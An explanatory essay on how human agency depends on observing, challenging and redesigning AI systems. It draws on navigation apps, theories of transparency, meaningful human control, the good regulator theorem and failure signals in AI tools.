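# How human agency relates to the ability to observe, challenge and redesign AI systems

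## What do agency, control and transparency mean here?

Human agency is the capacity of people to act and carry out their own purposes. People now do much of this through artificial intelligence (AI) software that ranks search results, picks the posts in a feed, screens loan applications or plans a drive. Few of the people who use these systems or live with their decisions know how they work. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that people keep control of an AI system only if someone can examine it, dispute what it does and change it. Others reply that knowing how to use a system well is often enough, just as most drivers can control a car without knowing how its gearbox works. Part of the disagreement comes from terminology, especially the word "transparency", which writers use for two nearly opposite things.

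How much a navigation app should tell its user depends on what she is doing. While driving, she has to watch the traffic, so the app should give the next turn and otherwise stay out of the way. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart argue that Google Maps would probably be dangerous if it obtrusively announced every change in road conditions, but that it can offer detailed information and settings at a safer moment, such as when the driver is planning a route. She may then want to know why the app prefers the motorway, how reliable its arrival times are, and how to stop it sending her down a lane she hates.

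Recent products aim for both. *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announced that Google Maps would show drivers the trade-offs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Waze, Google's other navigation app, had gained a "less chatty" mode with fewer alerts. These sources describe what designers intend, and neither is evidence that drivers end up with more control.

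### Basic and strong agency

The driver exercises basic agency, the capacity to act and carry out one's purposes, when she uses the app to reach a hospital in a town she does not know. At the kitchen table she exercises strong agency, the capacity to reflect on one's aims and means, plan over time and change how one acts. Andrada and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Applied to technology, basic agency is the ability to perform a task with a device, and strong agency is the ability to reflect on one's relationship with the device and rebuild it.

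Strong agency includes changing one's own behavior as well as adjusting the device. Suppose the driver notices that she no longer knows her own city and decides to leave her phone in her bag on Sundays. To make that decision, she needs some knowledge of how the app has affected her, but she doesn't need to know how it computes a route.

Andrada and colleagues use the distinction between basic and strong agency without claiming that it is correct, and they suspect that the two forms are more intertwined than the labels suggest. For example, a driver who ignores a suggested turn at speed because she remembers roadworks there is acting fluently and thinking about her means at the same time. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to say in positive terms what more elementary forms of agency are. It seems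 safest to treat "basic" and "strong" as regions of a scale.

### Influence and control

What a driver can do about a route depends partly on how the system chooses it. As Google described the system in 2020, Maps gathers live location data from people driving with the app, combines it with records of past traffic, and predicts conditions further into the trip. On the 280 freeway in Northern California, for example, the records might show cars moving at 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. The choice of route also depends on the road's surface, size and directness, on local government data about speed limits, tolls and restrictions, and on drivers' reports of incidents. DeepMind (2020), the AI laboratory that worked with Google on the predictions, described a neural network (a kind of model, explained below) that estimates the travel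 time for each cluster of neighbouring road segments. The system then ranks routes by arrival time.

Every driver with the app open influences it, whether or not she intends to or knows it. Her slow progress down the high street enters the data and may help send the next driver another way. Control requires more than this influence. A person controls a system to the extent that she can make it behave in line with her purposes and correct it when it doesn't.

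A driver using Waze can influence her routes without having any control over that influence. According to Google's help page *Get personalized navigation*, the app may avoid a street that a driver always takes a detour around, and this personalisation is on by default. A driver who doesn't know about the feature therefore shapes her future routes by habit, including habits she might prefer to break. A driver who knows about it can delete particular drives from her history or switch the feature off, which gives her some control over her influence, but only within this one feature.

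### Observing, challenging and redesigning

Andrada and colleagues write that access to a system's mechanisms gives people the potential to "understand, challenge or indeed redesign" it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others.

Observing means getting information about how a system works, what it does or how it affects its users. The trade-off display in Maps is a modest example. A driver might see that the other route is eight minutes longer and has no toll. She learns the consequences of each choice, but not how the system calculated the extra time.

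Challenging means disputing a system's output or use with someone who must answer and can change it. Drivers can report a closed lane, and Google uses such reports, but a report contributes data and is a challenge only if someone owes the driver an answer. A resident whose quiet street fills each morning with cars diverted by an app can see the effect, but she can't challenge it unless the company or the council provides someone who must hear her complaint and can act on it.

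Redesigning an AI system means changing how it will behave from now on, through settings, instructions, retraining or rules. A driver can make small changes to Google Maps by telling it to avoid tolls, highways or ferries, or to prefer fuel-efficient routes. Android Authority, a technology site, called these options underdeveloped and said that they cover only a small portion of what distinguishes one road from another. Google made a much larger change in 2020, after lockdowns had cut traffic worldwide by up to half and made old traffic records a poor guide. It changed its models to prioritize traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks. A driver could have noticed that her arrival times were wrong, but she could not have fixed the problem through the settings menu.

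### Seeing into a device and seeing through it

Reflective transparency is how far a person or group can see into a system's workings, make-up or effects. Transparency-in-use is how far a skilled user stops noticing a tool and attends to the task instead. The second usage comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. Its stock example is Heidegger's carpenter, who attends to the hammering rather than the hammer. Computer scientists also often call a process "transparent" when the user does not see it at all. A legislator who demands a transparent algorithm and a designer who promises a transparent interface may therefore mean opposite things.

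Either kind of transparency can occur without the other, which Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, calls a double dissociation. A mechanic driving a car with a slipping clutch may understand the fault completely, but the car does not disappear in use because the mechanic can think of little else. For a driver following the blue line to the hospital, the navigation system disappears in use even though the driver doesn't know how it works. A device can also fail to disappear when it is working properly. Wheeler observes in a later paper, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, that a tool may be fully intelligible to a technician and still take up all of its user's attention.

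Progress on one kind of transparency is therefore no evidence of progress on the other. A smoother interface does not show that anyone can inspect the system behind it, and publishing all of the app's code would not make it easier to use while driving. The two kinds may still conflict in practice because people have limited attention. Andrada and colleagues think a technology can have some of both, but probably not a high degree of both at once.

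They also divide each kind further. Reflective transparency comes in three types, according to what a person sees into:

- **Information transparency** is the disclosure of information about a system, such as its algorithms or its training data, so that people can judge whether it is fair, safe or lawful. Google gives a small example when it lists what goes into its fuel-efficient routes: the average consumption of vehicles in the region, the steepness of hills, stop-and-go traffic and the type of road.
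- **Material transparency** concerns the physical side: the hardware, the energy it uses, the mining behind it and the labour of the people who make and maintain it. A driver could know the routing algorithm by heart and still have no idea how much electricity a search consumes.
- **Transformational transparency** concerns changes in the user. Long reliance on satellite navigation can alter a person's ability to find her way, for better or worse, and she has no ready means of telling. Sometimes the change shows only when the device is missing and the user feels its absence as a loss of ability.

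Including transformational transparency widens the usual debate, because most demands for transparency in AI concern the machine. The driver who has forgotten her way around her own city lacks information about herself, which disclosing source code would not give her.

Andrada and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Richard Heersmink to describe transparency-in-use. Procedural transparency is how fluently a person can operate a device, and representational transparency is how easily she can interpret what it shows. A teenager may operate a phone's navigation app easily but be unable to read the map, while his grandmother reads the map easily but cannot find the button that starts the directions. Neither can yet use the app while keeping their attention on the road. A skilled user may still be aware of some aspects of a tool, provided that she can keep her attention on the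 task.

### How transparency bears on agency

Andrada and colleagues cross the two kinds of transparency with the two kinds of agency. Their grid, reworded and with examples from driving, looks like this:

| | Basic agency | Strong agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency-in-use** | Fluent action through a device depends on it. *Example: a driver follows the arrow through a busy junction with her eyes on the traffic.* | It can help or hinder. Easy handling gives people a basis for regulating a technology, but can also keep them from reflecting on it. *Example: a commuter who finds the route options easily can change them; the same ease may mean that she never asks whether the usual route suits her.* |
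| **Reflective transparency** | Too much of it, or the wrong sort at the wrong time, gets in the way. *Example: an explanation of the route covers the map during a lane change.* | Deliberating about a technology and reshaping one's use of it depend on it. *Example: before leaving, a driver compares the toll with the time saved and changes her settings.* |

In the grid's mixed cells, reflective transparency can hinder basic agency because information can stop people from acting, and transparency-in-use can hinder strong agency because ease of use can stop people from thinking. The grid is a conceptual analysis that separates effects designers might confuse. The paper does not measure how large these effects are or how often they occur.

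Real systems combine the two kinds of transparency to different degrees. The paper's example of a system that is easy to use but hard to see into is Edgerank, the algorithm Facebook used to select the posts its users saw. People interacted with their friends through it so smoothly that they barely noticed it, and they could do very little to inspect or customise it. Some industrial decision-support systems are probably the opposite, awkward to operate but open to inspection. A system that is both awkward and closed may still be useful, but people will struggle to understand or control it when it goes wrong. A navigation app partly avoids the conflict between ease of use and openness by showing more detail during planning and interrupting little during the journey.

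Agency is also only one standard for judging transparency. Andrada and colleagues allow that the type and degree of transparency needed to make a system trustworthy may differ from what people need to act well with it.

### Transparent to whom, and how far

Whether a system is transparent depends on who is looking at it and why. Wheeler gives the example of a computer that may be transparent to an engineer but is certainly not transparent to its owner. Transparency-in-use also varies between people, because it depends on skill. An interface that a taxi driver uses without having to think about it may baffle a visitor who has just hired a car. Purpose matters too, since a user deciding whether to trust an arrival time needs different information about the same product than a regulator checking the company's compliance with the law.

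Both kinds of transparency come in degrees. For reflective transparency, Andrada and colleagues also distinguish between what is visible in principle and what is visible in practice. In principle, every step an AI system takes can be explained, even if only a mind better than a human one could understand the explanation. In practice, much remains hidden, sometimes because a company withholds information. It may know its carbon footprint and choose not to publish it, or hide how its product works to protect a competitive advantage. A law or a change of policy could make that information available. In other cases, even the people who built the system do not fully understand it, so requiring disclosure would not make it fully transparent.

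### Why a neural network's designers cannot simply read off its reasons

That second situation is common with neural networks, the models behind most current AI. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by another number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the unit's output is

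*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*),

where the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a further adjustable number. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Large models have billions of weights, and together these determine what the network does with any input.

Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses them one by one. For example, to train a network that predicts travel times, developers start with roughly random weights and feed in the traffic data for a past journey whose duration they know. If the network predicts 14 minutes for a journey that took 19, a standard calculation determines whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this over many journeys until the errors are small. The developers decide on the arrangement of the units, the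 data and the measure of error, but the final weights result from the repeated adjustments.

In a conventional program, an engineer who wants to know why a road never appears in a route can look for the line of code that excludes it. A trained network has no such line. Its developers can print every weight, but a weight of 0.37 has no label, and its effect depends on many others. If the network has learned a pattern about school holidays, that pattern may be spread across thousands of weights that also serve other predictions. An engineer can therefore repeat the whole calculation, get 19 minutes again, and still be unable to give a reason that would make sense to a driver. Wheeler similarly says that people understand the algorithms that train these networks, but in many cases not the principles by which the trained networks classify things.

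The word "simply" matters, because researchers can recover part of what a network computes with much work. Andrada and colleagues insist that this difficulty does not excuse developers from disclosing what they do know. An engineer who cannot say why the network predicted 19 minutes can still say which data trained it, that the system ranks routes by arrival time, and how often its predictions are accurate. In 2020, for example, Google reported that its predicted arrival times had been consistently accurate for more than 97% of trips.

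## Why might control over an AI system require seeing into it?

Google's engineers could repair the app's arrival times in 2020 without working out the network's reasons from its weights, because they knew which traffic records the models relied on. Andrada and colleagues think control depends on some knowledge of this kind. They write that people can take control of AI systems "(arguably) only" by seeing into the systems' components to some degree and seeing that those components could be changed. They give little argument for this claim, though they also make a weaker one, which they call uncontroversial, that this kind of openness typically helps people gain control.

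The argument below is a reconstruction. Andrada and colleagues do not set it out, but it seems the most natural route to their conclusion.

1. A person who controls a system can correct it when it departs from her ends.
2. To correct it, she has to detect the departure and find what to change.
3. The system's outputs alone often reveal neither the departure nor what to change.
4. Control over a system therefore often requires information about it beyond its outputs, which means some degree of seeing in.

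This supports the claim that control "often" requires seeing into a system, which is weaker than the "only" that Andrada and colleagues use. It also doesn't specify what a person has to see. Information beyond the outputs could be a network's weights, the data its developers used, or what happened to people after the system made a decision about them.

### Correcting a system without a diagnosis

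Control surely includes correction, but people can also control a system by preventing trouble. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider an automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, and suggest that planners could give such cars separate lanes. But prevention requires at least as much knowledge as correction, because the planners have to know about the weakness before anyone gets hurt.

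The claim that correction requires finding what to change is easier to dispute. A person who gets a stilted translation from a chatbot can rephrase her request three times and keep the version that reads best, without ever learning what was wrong with the first. Developers do something similar on a vast scale when they train a neural network, also without diagnosing what is wrong. So a person need not know why a change works, but she still needs something she can vary and a way to tell a better result from a worse one. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that correction requires detecting the departure and having access to some change that reduces it.

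Trial and error also corrects a problem only after it has occurred. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970), writing in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), distinguished regulation that reacts to errors from regulation that reacts to their causes. A cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. If a stream of ice-cold air passes over the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin sense the cold and the body reacts before the error occurs. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. This hardly matters for a translation, but when a system sets drug doses, the error that prompts the correction may be the very harm that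 everyone wanted to prevent.

### When outputs are enough

Seeing an AI system's outputs is often enough to control it when errors are easy to notice and do little harm. A driver whose app sends her down a closed road can see the barrier and turn round, losing five minutes, without knowing how the app works. The argument that outputs are not enough is much stronger for errors that are rare, delayed or hidden.

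Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 uses, at random. A person who checks 100 outputs has about a 1% chance of finding one, because 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. For a 95% chance, she would have to check about 30,000, and she would still have to recognise the mistake. Feedback can also be late or missing. A lender finds out whether an approved loan was a good idea only after months or years, and never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

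Hidden errors may be the worst case for human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses an example from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited AI tool recommends it. The tool is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it, and this recommendation looks like any other. An auditor with a year's recommendations and a record of each applicant's sex and ethnicity could compare rejection rates and find that something was wrong without looking inside the model, but she probably wouldn't know what to change.

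Good results can also come from a faulty process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a well-known image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without a mistake. It relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs but not the husky ones, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Someone could discover this from outputs alone by showing it such a picture, but they would first have to suspect that the background mattered. The easiest way to form that suspicion is to look at the training photographs or at which parts of an image affect the answer.

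The reconstructed argument is therefore good for some errors and poor for others. Even where it is good, it supports access to records, training data and results at least as much as access to a network's inner workings.

### Meaningful human control

Understanding has another role in meaningful human control, a standard that grew out of the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to stay in control of such weapons, and so remain morally responsible for the use of force, but lacked a detailed theory of what this required. Having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to influence the process much.

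Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if she has guidance control over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act otherwise would change what she does in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who stays indoors while someone in the street needs his help may recognise the reason to go out but be unable to act on it. The process must also be her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knowingly chose to rely on it.

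Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They turn guidance control into two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons or the relevant facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

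A system can meet the tracking condition and still fail the tracing condition. The paper describes a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect the commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say whether this weapon tracks the relevant reasons. Even if it did, at least in the operation at hand, and would hold its fire if civilians appeared, it would still be outside meaningful human control, because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

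Of the two conditions, only tracing requires understanding. Tracking is a relation between a system's behaviour and people's reasons, and it can hold even if nobody knows how the system achieves it. Someone must be able to test the system to verify that relation, but the test might only involve observing its behaviour, for example by showing it huskies in the snow. Tracing requires understanding from only one person in the chain, who may be an engineer the user never meets. (Whether experts can look on everyone else's behalf is a further question.) Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still give users a role. They think that a pilot, for example, should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and that designers should not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

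Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the framework is deliberately vague on this so that it can fit different settings. The wording about capabilities and effects favours the less demanding reading, that knowing typical behaviour is enough. Kozlovski also quotes a 2024 remark by Santoni de Sio that supports this reading, which says that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing gaps in responsibility.

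Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general could learn most of this by testing what the weapon does, but someone would have to examine the software to assess the danger of tampering.

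An organisation also cannot satisfy tracing just by naming someone as responsible. After an automated car operated by Uber killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people disagreed about whether to blame the test driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators. Kozlovski points out that arbitrarily designating the driver as responsible would not be enough, because the driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it technically feasible to act on that responsibility.

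### Which reasons should a system track?

The tracking condition does not specify which kind of reasons a system should track. A motivating reason is the one for which somebody acts, while a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting. The two can differ when people are mistaken. A driver who turns left because she believes that the bridge is open has a motivating reason to turn left, but if the bridge is closed she has no normative one. In 2022 the philosopher Veluwenkamp objected that writers on meaningful human control had focused on motivating reasons, and argued that systems should track normative ones because the theories of responsibility behind the standard concern people's ability to act on good reasons.

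As Veluwenkamp recognises, this creates a problem on some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, where a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. Knowing that a system tracks good reasons would then not help identify who controls it. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to use tracing alone to identify the responsible person, which would make tracing, the condition that requires understanding, even more important.

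Kozlovski doubts that a system should always ignore bad reasons. A gambling addict might tell his automated car to take him to a casino, where he means to spend his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One reply is to fix in advance which reasons a system may weigh, which Siebert and colleagues call a moral operational design domain. Such rules could keep the car off lawns except in an emergency and stop it from judging its passenger's choice of destination. Another proposal ranks reasons from immediate intentions to distant plans and norms.

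Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do, even for a system that weighs only good reasons within agreed limits. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the matter, and it usually doesn't. Similarly, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might reasonably negotiate or punish. Kozlovski thinks it absurd to give each consideration a number and calculate the best response.

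If the problem is that "better" is vague, the decision-maker can choose a more precise meaning, although the choice will be arbitrary. Ruth Chang holds that a person can create a reason to choose an option by committing herself to it. Goodman has suggested that AI systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but if the cases are common, such a system would be of little use. Kozlovski leaves it to future research whether any of these replies can repair the framework.

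The objection also strengthens the case for seeing into the system, because an output does not show whether the reasons determined it. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B. The recommendation looks the same whether A had by far the stronger claim or the designers had written a rule for cases where the reasons do not settle the matter. A doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether there was a choice left for her to make. A list of points in A's favour would not help much, because there are points in B's favour too. Kozlovski argues that the doctor would need to see the trade-offs in the system's design.

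### Knowing what one is doing

Correction deals with what a system has already done, whereas the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe was interested in what people know while they act. She used the term "practical knowledge" for knowing what one is doing, and why, without having to observe oneself. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney (2025) use this idea to examine what happens when people delegate to AI. A man sketching a robot does not have to watch his hand to know what he is drawing. But if he has an AI tool draw the robot's arm, and a friend asks why he shaded it that way, he may have to answer that he doesn't know and that the tool just did it.

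People also give up some practical knowledge when they work with one another. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's whole plan, but she can still explain her action by what the crew is doing and refer further questions to the captain. Zhang and Varshney call this "epistemic deferment", a term from the philosopher Laurence. They argue that an AI tool could not play the captain's part because it lacks consciousness and so cannot share a purpose or take part in giving reasons.

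Their denial rests on a contested claim about machines, which they support with philosophical argument rather than experiments. The loss in their example is also limited. The sketcher still knows, without observation, that he is having a tool shade the arm and that he is doing so because he wants to finish the picture tonight. Likewise, a cook who sets a bread machine knows that she is making bread, though she may not know why it kneads for eleven minutes rather than twelve. Delegation removes knowledge of the finer details of an action, which matters when the details were part of the point, as they may be for an artist, or when the person owes somebody an explanation of them, as Herbert does.

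Seeing into the tool would not by itself restore the sketcher's practical knowledge, which is knowledge a person has without inspection. Zhang and Varshney note that a complete account of the calculation might contain nothing he recognises as a reason for shading an arm. Even if it did, he would have learned the reason by inspection. Reflective transparency can still help him decide what to ask for next time, and then the shading will be his own choice.

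### Does every good controller need a model?

Mathematics seems to offer a more rigorous argument that control requires seeing in. Conant and Ashby appeared to have proved that nothing can regulate a system well without a model of it, a result now known as the good regulator theorem. If they were right, people who control an AI system must have a model of that system.

A thermostat is the usual example, as in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). The state of the system, *S*, is the fluctuating temperature outside. The regulator's response, *R*, is the heating setting, and the two together determine the outcome, *Z*, which is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcome is as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy,

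*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the entropy falls to about 0.47, and if it is certain, to 0.

The proof starts from a thermostat that sometimes chooses high and sometimes low on equally cold days, and so produces two different room temperatures. If it always chose the setting that leads to the more common temperature, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. A regulator that keeps entropy as low as possible therefore cannot vary in this way. If the two settings produce the same temperature, the thermostat can drop one of them without loss. That leaves a single response to each state of the system, which is a function from *S* to *R*. Conant and Ashby called a regulator with such a function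 a model of the system.

This is much less than their title suggests. They noted that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, but only if it is unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that a regulator which merely copied the state would count as a "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator which did the same thing in every state would also count. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a room that is always at 40°C has zero entropy.

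Later work has tried to defend the intuition that a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. Wentworth showed that a regulator does need a model in a more ordinary sense if it receives information now, must make the best possible decision later, has to store as little as possible in between, and does not yet know which of many tasks it will face. It must then store the probability of each possible state of the system, given what it has observed. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses weaker assumptions and proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones, so the theorem does not guarantee that a person controlling an AI system has any idea how it works.

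Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Here it means an estimate of the probability, *P*, that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that do not change. The agent can see the current state. For every goal made up of at most *n* successive sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

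|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101, so more capable agents yield more accurate models.

In effect, the method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a delivery robot often calls a lift, and an observer wants to know how likely the lift is to come promptly. She gives the robot a choice of two goals: the lift comes promptly at most *k* times in the next 20 calls, or more than *k* times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot will choose the more likely goal, which is "more than *k*" when *k* is small, and switch as *k* rises. If it switches at around 15, the observer can infer, without looking inside the robot, that the lift probably comes promptly about three times in four.

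Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random or have a narrower range of goals. However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. They also caution that the theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, not whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows.

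### Is a model inside a skill a way of seeing in?

Applying this result to human control means treating the person as the agent and the AI system as her environment. The analogy is loose, because companies update their products, which changes the probabilities, and nobody comes close to the best possible performance on every goal of a given length. Still, it makes it plausible that a person who can get an AI system to do many different things over many steps has learned a good deal about how it responds. Someone who asks for one thing at a time and judges each result as it comes may need to learn very little.

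A skilled user's knowledge may be implicit. Conant and Ashby allowed that a regulator's model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", without anyone setting out to build it. For example, a translator who works with an AI tool may learn to slow down whenever a sentence contains two negatives, because the tool often gets such sentences wrong. She may be unable to explain this herself, but a patient observer could work it out from her behaviour, much as Richens and colleagues recover probabilities from an agent's choices.

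An implicit model like this serves basic agency, but it does not by itself give her reflective access, because she cannot deliberate about an expectation she doesn't know she has. If a colleague asks why she has slowed down, she may notice the pattern. She can then warn other translators, complain to the developer or decide to translate such sentences without the tool. She now has some reflective access, but only to the tool's behaviour. She can predict its mistakes without knowing what causes them.

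The difference matters when the tool changes. Suppose an update fixes the tool's trouble with double negatives but makes it more likely to get dates wrong. A translator who has put her expectations into words can check whether they still hold by testing the new version before she relies on it. A translator who has only the habit will keep slowing down at double negatives and will probably learn about the date errors from a client.

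## When is it enough to act through a tool without understanding it?

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that skilled people generally focus on their work rather than on their tools. The translator who slows down at double negatives without knowing why uses her tool in much the same way. She has adapted to its quirks, but her attention is on the sentence, and for most of the working day she has no reason to think about the tool.

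### Tools in use, in trouble and under study

Heidegger distinguished three ways in which people encounter things, and Wheeler applies them to technology. A tool is ready-to-hand when someone uses it skilfully and without disruption, as a carpenter uses a hammer. A thing is present-at-hand when someone stands back and considers it as an object with measurable properties, such as a hammer's weight in kilos. Between the two is the un-ready-to-hand, a tool that has broken or otherwise disturbed the work. For example, a driver with a puncture sees a damaged tyre rather than a lump of rubber of a certain mass.

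This middle category covers a wide range. A driver may compensate for a slightly weak clutch almost without noticing, while a mechanic may need theoretical knowledge to find out why an engine fault keeps coming back. Wheeler describes the range as a scale of intrusion. Roughly, the more a device intrudes, the more its user has to think about it.

Thinking about a tool can hinder its use because the tool and the task compete for the same attention. Wheeler borrows the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind person who finds her way with a cane. When she uses it well, she perceives the kerb at the far end of the cane rather than the cane itself. If she had to work out where the kerb was from the pressure against her palm, she would walk more slowly and might trip. Shoppers have a milder version of this problem. Wheeler cites Kalnikaitė and colleagues, who observed that people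 buying cheap, familiar goods rely on a few pieces of information, and that phone apps meant to help them tend to disrupt their shopping by giving them far more.

Many designers have therefore aimed for tools that nobody notices. A well-known book on web design is titled *Don't Make Me Think*. But this advice suits people who already know what they are looking for. Reicherts and Rogers studied Tableau, a program that lets non-experts turn complex data into charts in a few clicks. It will draw any chart that fits the type of data, including unhelpful ones. The researchers added a conversational assistant, secretly operated by a person, that prompted users to think about which chart to choose. They concluded that such prompting suits new or open-ended problems and the ordinary interface suits familiar ones.

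### When a classifier disagrees with its user

Wheeler worries that when people use AI smoothly, they may not notice that its categories differ from their own. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took a neural network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. They altered some of the car pictures too slightly for people to see, and the network no longer classified them as cars. Developers can add such pictures to the training data, but the network will probably still misclassify others. Wheeler concludes that these networks will sometimes categorize things differently from people.

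Wheeler illustrates the danger with a shopping trolley. The real iCart had a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed what shoppers did. Wheeler imagines a later version in which a neural network assigns the categories and the display shows them as a simple colour code. A shopper would soon act on the colours without thinking about them. If the network put a sugary cereal bar among the healthy products, she would buy it and notice nothing odd. The harm would be a few unhealthy snacks, but Wheeler thinks it is a short step from there to more worrying cases.

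The smart trolley is a thought experiment, and the evidence behind it comes from pictures that researchers altered on purpose, so it doesn't show how often a network and a shopper would disagree about ordinary groceries. A shopper would notice some disagreements, since a healthy rating for a box of doughnuts would probably make her check the scanner. But she might not notice wrong ratings for products she can't judge herself, and those are the products for which she most needs the display.

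When the shopper and the network disagree, the network is sometimes right. If the display gives a poor rating to a granola she has always thought wholesome, the rating may accurately reflect the sugar in it. Wheeler notes that such networks outperform human experts in many domains. He would like displays that people notice without having to stop, as drivers notice road signs. Even with such a display, the shopper would need some idea of which disagreements to take seriously.

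### Knowing when to stop relying on a tool

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that using a tool skilfully includes knowing when to stop relying on it and start examining it. A gardener can see a crack in a shovel and feel that something is wrong when she picks it up. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists train to recognise how scans go wrong. If a patient stops holding his breath, for example, they pause the scan because they know the image will be inaccurate.

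The crack and the patient's breathing are failure signals, which show the user in time that a tool may be going wrong. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly lack them. Researchers know that these systems become less reliable when the input is unlike the training data, and that they can depend on patterns that don't always hold, as when an image recogniser mistakes other bright yellow objects for bananas. But a user looking at a single output often can't tell whether either problem has occurred. Confidence scores are a poor substitute for failure signals, because a system can give a high score to a wildly wrong answer.

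An invented example shows how much a failure signal can help. Suppose that an AI tool gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that its user, working alone, would be right 80% of the time on any question, including those the tool gets wrong. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she does best to accept them all. If she replaces one answer in ten, at random, with her own, her accuracy falls to 89%. But if a signal marked all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, she could replace only the marked answers and be right 98% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). If the signal marked only half the wrong answers, and still none of the right ones, she would be right 94% of the time.

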